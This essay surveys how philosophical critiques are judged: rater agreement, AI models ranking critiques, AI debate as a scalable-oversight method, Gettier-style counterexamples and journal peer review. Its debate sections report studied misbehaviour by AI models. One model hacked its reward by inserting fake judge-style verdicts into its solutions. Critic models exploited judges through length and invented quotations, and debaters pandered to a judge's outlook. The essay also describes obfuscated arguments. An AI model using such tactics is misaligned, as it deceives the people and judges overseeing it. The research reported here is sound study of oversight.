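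The team measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between scores, with half the weight on the overall score. A value of 0 means identical ratings. Before the discussion, the raters' scores differed from the average of everyone's final scores by 0.081 to 0.127, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. Some of that closeness is automatic, because each person's final scores are part of the average. OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025), the best model they tested, differed from that average by 0.169.

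People may also converge because they tire of arguing, but one result suggests this wasn't the only cause. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she had seen anyone else's, and her distance from the group's eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had the best AI judges' ratings to hand while she rechecked, but thought they helped much less than looking again.

Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to gaps of 0.3 or less. Raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. If they had been rating critiques by whether they liked the conclusion, their ratings of this one should have differed.

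Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters couldn't accept each other's reading of the text. Another was over a critique of the view that only interference by other people makes a person unfree, so poverty does not. According to the critique, it is odd to say that someone whose government removes their legs at birth is unfree to walk but someone born without legs is not. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

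The last was about a proposal that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. A critic replied that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because they disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that point into account.

### Whether a small circle can be right together

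Four of the six raters are among the paper's authors, and one of the position texts is a blog post by one of them, Caspar Oesterheld. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the team ranks AI models by how well they match her overall scores, so a model's "error" on that ranking is how far it differs from her scores. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

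Researchers can test how well agreement indicates correctness in fields with known answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested five AI models on judging whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best panel of three, deciding by majority vote, 89.61 per cent. Voting added almost nothing because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that discussion can lead AI judges to abandon correct answers. They gave the judges true or false background beliefs about a technology, had them read a debate about it, and let them discuss their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer in 16.5 per cent of cases, while outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted it in only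 8.6 per cent. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent respectively.

Six people may be more alike than six philosophers picked at random, even though they aren't copies of one model. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews datasets in which people rate arguments. It found that the raters came from too narrow a range of backgrounds and that reports on the datasets said too little about who the raters were, which biases both the datasets and the models trained on them.

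So the agreement probably shows accuracy for critiques like those about Aunt Dahlia, where a stranger can follow the reasons and check them. It is much weaker evidence for critiques like those about the government that removes people's legs, where the rating depends on how a comparison strikes the reader. The rater test doesn't show how many of the 951 critiques are of each kind. If philosophers from other traditions rated the same 52 critiques and agreed with the original six before any discussion, that would be much better evidence of accuracy than further agreement within the group.

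### How well AI models judge critiques

To rank models, Cooper and colleagues compared pairs of critiques of the same position. Let r₁ and r₂ be Cooper's overall ratings of the two, with r₁ the higher, and let m₁ and m₂ be the model's. The loss for the pair is

- 0 if m₁ > m₂ (the model puts them in the same order)
- (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if m₁ = m₂ (the model rates them equally)
- r₁ − r₂ if m₁ < m₂ (the model reverses them)

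The weighted ranking error is the average loss over all the pairs for a position, averaged again over positions. If Cooper rated two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reversed them would lose only 0.02, which is sensible because so small a gap may be noise. (The paper's printed formula for ties uses the model's own gap, which is always zero, but its worked example halves Cooper's gap.)

The measure does not account for how high the scores are. A model could give the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.9 without being penalized, as long as it gave the successful one 0.95. The team therefore also reports the measure of disagreement from the rater test, which does penalize inflated scores. GPT-5 ranked first on both measures.

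These are some of the ranking errors, from 856 pairs of critiques across 255 positions:

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

A judge who rates at random reverses about half the pairs, so a judge who reversed every pair would score about 0.35. GPT-5's score of 0.080 is a little under a quarter of that. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company, and two small models did no better than chance. The differences among the top few models are within the margin of error, which was about 0.016 for GPT-5. The rankings may also overrate models that recognize who wrote a critique, since the team's own long critiques are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately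 weak.

Letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering hardly helped. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended reasoning mainly in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and that the habits this teaches don't carry over to conceptual questions, but they didn't test this.

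The paper went online in July 2026, but the newest of these models dates from August 2025. Stronger models have come out since, and nobody seems to have published their scores on this dataset.

The closest newer measurement is a small study outside philosophy. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, grade 35 counterarguments that master's students had written on topics such as whether humans are born with a capacity for language. Two fellow students and a teacher graded the same work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement beyond chance between the models and the people was 0.33 for all models but one. Adewumi and colleagues call this general alignment, which seems generous.

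### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems on something like a seminar exchange. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first says Bali won't work because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge can then check how long the express service takes instead of comparing every possible holiday.

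The hope behind training AI systems through debate was that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so training both debaters to win would push them towards the truth. If that worked, people could supervise systems that knew far more than they did. In an early test, a simple program that could see only six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59 per cent correctly. When two debaters chose the pixels, it identified 89 per cent.

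In later experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see, and much less when the judge saw everything. That is a poor sign for philosophy, where the judge can usually see the whole argument but has trouble evaluating it.

In a 2026 study of debate by Carro and colleagues, 507 participants answered questions with two possible answers about little-known technologies. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Among participants who read a debate between two AI models and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. This gain is encouraging, but random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. Accuracy among those who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial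 Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. In the 2026 study, groups of human judges were right 63.0 per cent of the time before they discussed the debate and 62.2 per cent afterwards, so discussion added nothing.

AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, and a weaker one judged the solutions with or without a critic. The critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge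 at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its objections instead of just reporting them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of reply after the critic's opening statement brought no measurable improvement.

### Training on debates

Most of these studies tested whether debate helps a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers use the judge's verdicts as a reward signal. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn reward without doing the task well.

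The Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge became more approving as the solutions got worse, because the model had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own verdict. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

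In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each side's reward was its share of the votes. This kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when trained on the correct answers, so debate closed a little under half the gap.

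The critic had to be restricted during training because, when it could write as much as it liked, it won nearly every exchange by length alone. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something prevents it. They limited critiques to 150 words, which also leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Even then, the critic mixed real objections with quibbles about wording. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only when the solution lost votes, and by the end it rarely conceded anything. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Philosophy students face a milder version of the same incentive in departments that admire a devastating question more than a fair one.

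### Obfuscated arguments

An honest and able critic can still fail to find the flaw in a bad argument. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater argues for a false answer in many steps that each look plausible, and may not know which step is wrong. The opponent knows the answer is false but can't find the bad step either, so the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted.

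If an argument has twenty independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to be right, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all of them are right. So the opponent could fairly say that there is probably a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge needs a way to tell the two situations apart, and looking at any single step won't help, since each one is probably fine.

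Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different form of debate in 2025. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes it as progress on the problem. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other states how probable each of them is. If the first debater disputes an estimate, the debate continues over that estimate. The second debater can rate each step as likely but not certain, and so express doubt about the whole claim without locating the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one needs, provided that the result doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability.

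Philosophers seldom have probabilities precise enough to know whether an argument meets that condition. Cooper and colleagues think obfuscation may be a bigger problem in philosophy than elsewhere, and they included the clarity score partly for that reason. The score penalizes a critique when nobody can tell exactly what it claims, but a long argument would pass if every sentence in it were clear.

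### Debate without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could see that ordinary training was going wrong only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, they would have seen a rising reward, which looks like learning. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers, and they expect AI judges to have more trouble there telling sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning.

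*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions. The researchers recorded which side each model favoured before any debate, then assigned the judge an outlook. When models could choose a side, they tended to defend the one that suited the judge's outlook over the one they had favoured. They persuaded judges more often when they argued for the side they had favoured, yet in direct comparisons their arguments for the other side were rated higher for quality. Because these questions have no answer key, researchers can't check whether persuasiveness or rated quality goes with correct answers, and a developer has to choose which to reward.

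The format matters too. A debate about whether the mind is physical would reward the judge's leanings, much as a panel's labels would reward the majority's. Developers could instead have models debate whether a particular critique succeeds, a kind of question that Cooper's raters could often settle. They could also let the critic agree with the argument, as Elasky and colleagues did, so that it can be rewarded without attacking sound reasoning.

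Faults in reasoning can have a partial answer key. Someone could take an argument that specialists regard as valid, remove a premise or shift the meaning of a word halfway through, and reward the critic for finding the change and for not faulting the original. This would train critics on mistakes that people already know how to make. It would not reward them for noticing something like the question Singer took from that lunch, because nobody would have thought to plant it.

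## Counterexamples: testing a general claim against cases

Some seminar objections consist of a short example. Suppose a speaker says that to lie is to say something you believe is false, and a listener mentions an actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark. The actor believes this is false, so by the speaker's definition he is lying, yet hardly anyone would call him a liar. The speaker can give up the definition, insist that the actor is lying, or add a condition, such as that a liar wants the audience to believe him.

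Philosophers often test general claims by the method of cases. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022) describes the usual picture, in which a theory implies how people should judge an imagined case, and philosophers count their actual judgement for or against the theory. Outside logic, this is the closest most philosophers come to running an experiment. A general claim has implications for cases its proponent never considered, so other people can look for a case where the implication seems wrong. But unlike a physicist's instrument reading, the result is itself a judgement, and the feedback is only as good as that judgement.

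### Gettier's two cases

The best-known run of counterexamples concerns knowledge. According to Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, British philosophers in the 1940s and 1950s were already looking for conditions that every case of knowledge meets and nothing else does. A common answer was that a person knows something if and only if:

- it is true
- the person believes it
- the person is justified in believing it

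The third condition rules out lucky guesses. Someone who picks a horse by sticking a pin in the list of runners may correctly believe that it will win, but doesn't know that it will.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. He also assumed that if she is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing that too.

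In his first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His conclusion is therefore true, and he has good reason to believe it, but he doesn't seem to know it.

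In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's Ford turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Most philosophers who read the paper agreed that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. They could have avoided this conclusion by rejecting one of Gettier's assumptions, but that has implausible consequences. If nobody can be justified in believing a falsehood, for example, then a traveller who trusts a misprinted timetable isn't justified, and neither are most people who rely on ordinary evidence. The cases don't show what the missing condition is, or whether there is one.

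### Repairs and further cases

Each of Smith's conclusions rests on a false belief, the first that Jones will get the job and the second that Jones owns a Ford. Michael Clark proposed in the same year that a person knows something only if their grounds for believing it are all true, as are the grounds for those grounds, and so on. The blog post *Outline of Clark's "Knowledge and Grounds"* (2012) gives his example of why the whole chain matters. Brown, who is usually reliable, tells Smith that Jones owns a Ford. Jones does own one, but Brown has mixed him up with someone else. The mistake is in Brown's grounds, since it is true that a reliable friend told Smith so.

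In 1964 *Analysis*, the journal that had published Gettier and Clark, printed a two-page reply, *Mr. Clark's Definition of 'Knowledge'*. One common objection is that Clark's condition is too strict. A detective with ten good pieces of evidence can know that the butler did it even if one of them turns out to be false. A natural amendment is to bar only the falsehoods that a belief depends on. That handles the detective and both of Gettier's cases, but it doesn't help with a case that contains no false premise.

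*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) describes such a case. Henry is driving through the countryside and sees a barn, and most people would say he knows it is a barn. Then we learn that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, but any of the facades would have fooled him. Goldman thought we would now be strongly inclined to withdraw the claim that Henry knows. Henry simply looks and believes, so a rule against false premises doesn't exclude the case. The case also counts against Goldman's own 1967 theory, which required the fact to cause the belief, because the barn does cause Henry's belief.

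Goldman then proposed that to know something, a person must be able to tell the truth apart from the relevant alternatives. In Henry's district, a facade is a relevant alternative. A single facade three hundred miles away presumably isn't, but the proposal has no rule for deciding which alternatives are relevant. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed a sharper condition, roughly that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. If Henry had been looking at a facade, he would still have believed it was a barn, so by this condition he doesn't know that it's a barn.

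Saul Kripke answered Nozick by changing the barn example. Suppose the barn Henry sees is red, and nobody can make red facades. On Nozick's condition, Henry can know that he sees a red barn, because if there had been no red barn, he wouldn't have believed there was one. But he doesn't know that he sees a barn, because if there had been no barn, he might have seen a white facade and believed it was a barn. Few people can accept that Henry could know he sees a red barn without knowing he sees a barn.

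In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for producing such cases against any proposed condition for knowledge that a false belief could meet. It starts with someone whose belief meets the condition but is false through bad luck, then adds good luck that makes the belief true. The belief still meets the condition, but the person doesn't seem to know. Her recipe suggests that every repair either faces a new counterexample or requires something that guarantees truth, which would rule out most ordinary knowledge. Timothy Williamson took the failed repairs as a sign that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any repair has succeeded.

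Philosophers did learn that a false premise isn't the whole problem, that what would have happened in slightly different circumstances seems to matter, and that some appealing conditions have absurd consequences. But each lesson depends on accepting a judgment about a case.

### Counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematicians also have to choose between amending a claim and rejecting a case. The philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos illustrated this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. The class discusses Euler's claim that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

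One pupil calls the hollow cube a monster and refuses to count it as a polyhedron, a response Lakatos named monster-barring. This can always save the theorem, because a person can keep tightening the definition of "polyhedron" until it excludes every counterexample, but the theorem then covers less and less. Other pupils keep the claim and list the exceptions, though they don't know whether the list is complete.

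Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had proved Euler's claim by imagining the solid's surface as rubber, removing one face and stretching the rest flat. This can't be done with the hollow cube, because its surface is in two separate pieces. The class can therefore add the failed step to the theorem as a condition, so that it covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once you remove a face. From the counterexample, they learn why the theorem holds for those solids.

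Philosophers who say that Smith does know, despite the coins, respond somewhat like the pupil who bars the monster, since both protect a general claim by deciding how a word applies. But Lakatos's pupils have more to check their claims against. They can all count the hollow cube's edges, and they can judge a new definition of "polyhedron" by the theorems it lets them prove. Nobody had a proof that justified true belief is knowledge, so Gettier's readers couldn't look for a faulty step in one. They could see that something was missing, but had to guess what it was and test each guess on more cases.

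### Whether a good theory can overrule a verdict

In *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003), the philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that Gettier's cases may not refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. People used to call whales fish, and zoologists didn't revise their theory of fish to fit. Weatherson adopts David Lewis's view that a word refers to whatever best combines fitting how people use the word with marking a significant, natural division in the world. Justified true belief agrees with nearly all our judgements about who knows what, and it is short and systematic. Each repair fits a few more of these judgements, but adds a complicated condition. So the definition may be right, and we may be wrong to think that Smith lacks knowledge, though Weatherson didn't claim to have shown this.

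Williamson defended the verdicts in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). He argued that we use the same ability to judge that Smith doesn't know as we use to judge that a colleague doesn't know when the train leaves. On this view, philosophers have no special faculty of intuition for sceptics to discredit, and someone who distrusts the judgement about Smith has to explain why she trusts everyday judgements like the one about the colleague. Cases like Smith's also occur in ordinary life. Anyone could look at a stopped clock at the moment it shows the right time, as the man in Bertrand Russell's example does.

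Williamson can allow that people with a good ability sometimes misapply it, and Weatherson can allow that judgements about cases are evidence. They would still disagree about how tidy a theory must be to outweigh a firm judgement about a case. Zoologists could use anatomy and breeding to classify whales, but nobody has a comparable independent source of evidence about knowledge. The required tidiness probably varies with the case. For example, Ernest Sosa, a leading theorist of knowledge, holds that Henry does know, in at least one sense, that he sees a barn. It is harder to say that Smith knows something about his own pocket because he counted the coins in someone else's.

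That last consideration is a reason for the verdict, and Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen argue that philosophers rest their verdicts on such reasons rather than on intuition. Horvath largely agrees. Gettier's paper fits this account. After saying it is clear that Smith doesn't know, Gettier adds that the belief is true because of the coins in Smith's pocket, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's. A critic can examine that explanation like any other argument. But it supports the verdict only if a person can't know something when his reasons have nothing to do with what makes it true, and people mostly accept that principle because of cases like this one.

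### Whether other people share the verdict

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most American students with Western backgrounds denied that the person in a Gettier case had knowledge, but only 43 per cent of East Asian and 39 per cent of South Asian students did. If philosophers' verdicts only reflected their upbringing, that would seriously undermine the method of cases, but the study had only 23 people in each of the two Asian groups.

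Stich then joined a larger test, *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. The researchers analysed only the answers of the 245 people who thought the main character's belief was justified in every story, because an unjustified belief doesn't test the definition. In one story, Paul's wife is late home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a woman with her name. The patient is a stranger, but his wife is in another hospital. The researchers asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital, and then whether he knows or only feels as if he knows.

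On the second question, between 65 and 95 per cent chose "only feels", depending on the country and the story, and the four countries didn't differ reliably. On the plain question, roughly two thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said the character knew. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the Bengali verb *jáná* can also mean something closer to "believe".

The same group then tested the hospital story in 24 places and 17 languages. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, by Machery, Stich and colleagues, reports answers from the 2,230 people who remained after exclusions. When the question contrasted knowing with thinking you know, roughly 70 to 90 per cent denied knowledge in every place but one, a sample of about 20 Bedouins in Israel. Answers to the plain question varied more. Most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and most of the Bedouins, said that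 Paul knew, while many other places were split almost evenly. The contrast question may nudge people towards denying knowledge, but in the four-country study it drew far fewer denials after a story about ordinary knowledge, so its wording can't fully explain the denials.

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran the largest test, with 4,724 people in 19 countries and regions after they had excluded about half the participants. They used stories like Henry's, in which the character correctly identifies something despite lookalikes. Each story also had a version with no lookalikes and a version in which the character picks a fake. These are the percentages of people who said that the character knew:

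| Story | No lookalikes | Right by luck | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare squirrel | 71 | 60 | 23 |
| Barn | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| Diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 |
| All three | 57 | 43 | 18 |

In all three stories, luck lowered the percentage of participants who attributed knowledge, but only by 11 to 17 points. They summarize the result as people being 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary version. That figure matches the ratio of the odds, while the percentages differ by a factor of about 1.3. Half the participants said that the man among the fake barns knew he was looking at a barn. Goldman expected most people to withdraw the claim that he knew, but these participants mostly didn't. The diamond story also gives a reason for caution about the survey, since only 35 per cent attributed knowledge even in the ordinary version.

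So people across many cultures do seem to distinguish knowledge from justified true belief, and their verdict is much firmer on the hospital story than on the barns. Culture may still matter for finer distinctions. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, describes three experiments comparing cases where the character has genuine evidence with cases where the evidence only appears genuine. Some of the results differed between the United States and India.

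If philosophers want to describe what people mean by "know", wide agreement in how people use the word is close to ground truth, but it is only evidence if they want to say what knowledge is, or whether it deserves the importance people give it.

Machery himself remains a critic, arguing in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that philosophers should stop relying on cases that are unusual or that separate features that normally go together, because people's judgements about such cases vary with things irrelevant to the truth. For instance, the order in which people read the cases affects some verdicts. In the 24-site study, more conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. To show the size of the effect, the researchers calculated that if 80 per cent of the least conscientious people denied it, about 60 per cent of the most conscientious would. Nobody knows why the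 groups differ. Machery thinks we should suspend judgement if neither has a better claim to be right.

One result in that study supports the philosophers' answer. People who scored highest on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers had two to three times the odds of denying knowledge as people who scored zero. Careful thinkers could share a bias, but this gives some reason to prefer their answer. It is also hard to decide where Machery's restriction should apply. Smith's coins are an odd case and the stopped clock is not, yet most philosophers judge them alike.

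### Machine-made counterexamples

Zagzebski's recipe is simple enough for a language model to follow thousands of times. Checking the results is partly mechanical. If a game is defined as an activity done for fun, and a story describes a professional poker player who is miserable at the table, a program can confirm that the definition excludes his poker, but not that his poker is still a game. Even checking what a definition excludes takes judgement when its wording is vague.

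*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), named after a pastime of philosophy graduate students, tested language models on the whole cycle of counterexample and revision. The study began with short definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another rewrote the definition to deal with it, and the two steps repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds, and in a separate experiment three models from different companies took turns for fifty.

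Five people with philosophical training, including Drucker and Mahowald, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from early rounds. They accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus accepted 60 per cent of the same set. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people, and 0.42 between Opus and their majority verdicts.

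Everyone accepted the miserable poker player as a counterexample. One case against defining neighbours as people in close proximity was a farming family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. Everyone rejected it because two miles can be close in the country. Four of the five people said children's make-believe without rules isn't a game, while Opus said it is, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists.

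The cycle helped for about two rounds and then mostly made the definitions longer. In the fifty-round experiment, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round, and the share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent. A better definition is harder to attack, but these weren't getting more accurate, so improvement doesn't explain the fall. Opus accepted counterexamples about twice as often as the people did, so the true shares were probably lower. Letting the models see the earlier rounds didn't help.

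The study's design may have caused some of this. Drucker and Mahowald instructed the repairing model to revise the definition each time, so it rewrote the definition even when the counterexample was bad. A philosopher would often have rejected such a counterexample, replying for instance that two miles is close enough. The model was told not to merely list exceptions, but the long definitions became lists of special cases, much like the definitions of the pupils who never went back to the proof. Some repairs also undid earlier ones. In definitions of an expert, the requirement to understand principles as well as facts came and went about four times in each ten-round run. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the percentages may be out of date, but a better model given the same instructions would still have to revise a sound definition whenever it was given a bad counterexample.

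A model's verdicts on famous cases are no more independent than if it had been put through Andow's drill. In 2022, Horvath counted about 15,000 Google Scholar results for "Gettier problem", and a model trained on such texts will probably say that Smith lacks knowledge, even if it couldn't have worked that out itself. New cases are a better test, but a developer needs people to judge them.

Developers could make more use of those human judgements by keeping a bank of cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the poker player. They could test every revised definition on the whole bank, as programmers rerun old tests after changing code, to catch repairs that undo earlier ones. The repairing model could reject a case if it gave a reason. A definition with a long list of exceptions could still pass every test, so developers would also have to penalise length and decide how much extra length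 to accept for one more correct verdict. Weatherson and his critics disagree about much the same trade-off.

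## Publication and peer standing

A philosopher usually sends her theory to a journal once it has survived the objections and counterexamples that she and her colleagues could think of. Most of the people who judged her work before then knew her and could ask what she meant, but at the journal, strangers decide from the text alone whether the paper is worth publishing. If they accept it, other philosophers may cite it, invite her to speak and offer her a job, and her reputation will make people more willing to read her next paper.

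### From submission to verdict

She first removes her name from the manuscript. Under Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, for example, neither the editor for the paper's area of philosophy nor the referees know who wrote it, and the author doesn't learn who handled or refereed it. Philosophers call this triple-anonymous review. Only the managing editors know everyone's identity, and they approve the area editor's decision except in unusual cases, such as bias or negligence.

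Editors reject many papers without consulting referees, which is called desk rejection. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number* (2025), a post on a news site for philosophers, reports that *The Journal of Philosophy* received 403 papers in the first half of 2025. By 1 July its editors had desk-rejected 192 of them, after 17 days on average. They had rejected another 63 with comments, asked nine authors to revise and resubmit, and accepted one paper, while 108 were still in progress. The single acceptance makes the journal look more selective than it is, because the count leaves out papers that arrived in 2024 and were accepted in 2025, and because leading journals rarely accept a paper without asking for changes first.

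Authors learn little from a desk rejection. PJIP (2024), a project that compares philosophy journals, found that 22 journals returned an average of 45 per cent of papers with comments in 2023. The editors of *The Journal of Philosophy* promise comments only when they keep a paper for six months or more, though they usually pass on any constructive reports they have.

Papers that pass the editors' initial screening usually go to one to three referees, who are hard to find. At 13 journals in the PJIP survey, people accepted only 44 per cent of invitations to review, and at 27 journals external review took 95 days on average. According to Mind's *General Instructions*, the editors reject a paper if the advice is straightforwardly negative, and consider it for a final decision if the advice is uniformly and strongly positive. When the advice is mixed, as it often is, they occasionally invite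 the author to revise.

An author invited to revise a paper has a good chance of having it accepted. In an American Philosophical Association survey where authors report how journals treated them, 106 of the 131 papers that received a request for revisions or a conditional acceptance from *Philosophical Studies* were eventually accepted.

Philosophers go through journal review much less often than they face objections in seminars. Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period* (2026) notes that *Mind* allows each author only one submission in any twelve months, and a reader reported the same rule at *The Philosophical Review*.

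### Why most papers fail

The PJIP survey found an average acceptance rate of 21.1 per cent across 50 philosophy journals, but the best-known journals accept a far smaller share of submissions. The table adds later figures from *The Journal of Philosophy*'s notes to authors, Daily Nous's *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)* and the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy*'s *Acceptance rates and review time*.

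| Journal | Period | Accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | 2023 | 1.5 |
| *The Journal of Philosophy* | March to May 2024 | 1.6 |
| *The Philosophical Review* | 2023 | 2.2 |
| *Philosophy and Public Affairs* | 2023 | 3.3 |
| *Political Philosophy* | 2024 | 7 |
| *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* | 2025 | 16.3 |
| Average of 50 journals | 2023 | 21.1 |

The APA's page *Journal of Philosophy* gives an acceptance rate of 21.55 per cent, based on authors' own reports. That is more than ten times the journal's own figure, presumably because authors are more likely to report acceptances than rejections.

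Acceptance rates are low partly because journals have limited space. *The Journal of Philosophy* publishes about thirty papers a year, in monthly issues of 56 or 60 pages. If it receives 800 submissions, the editors have to reject about 96 per cent of them, however good they are. The *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy* accepted 61 per cent of 42 submissions in 2021 and 16.3 per cent of 88 in 2025, and a decline in the quality of philosophers' work is unlikely to explain the drop. Handfield and Zollman, in *Rejection Rates Should Not Be a Measure of Journal Quality*, suggest that philosophy journals may also try to keep their rejection rates high.

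A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a paper is unsound. Leiter Reports' *Just to put journal submissions in perspective* (2022) describes a paper that one top journal desk-rejected and another rejected after asking for revisions. A third published it, and the *Philosopher's Annual* then named it one of the ten best papers of the year.

### What editors and referees reward

When editors first screen a paper, they look mainly for novelty and fit. The editors of *The Journal of Philosophy* want "sustained, original contributions to meaningful debates in the field". They don't publish papers that are mainly historical, and they aren't currently considering experimental philosophy, which would exclude studies like the surveys on Gettier's cases. They reject even an excellent argument if it doesn't concern a question they think philosophers are, or should be, discussing.

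Referees put more weight on rigour. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, worries that they recommend rejection merely because they can think of objections. A trained philosopher can find an objection to almost any paper, so a referee who does this will approve very little. In *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (Daily Nous, 2023), Chappell suggests that referees instead ask how interesting and original the paper is, whether it contains egregious errors, how cogent its main arguments are, and whether other experts would share their verdict. A referee could answer all of these questions in the paper's favour and still think its conclusion is false.

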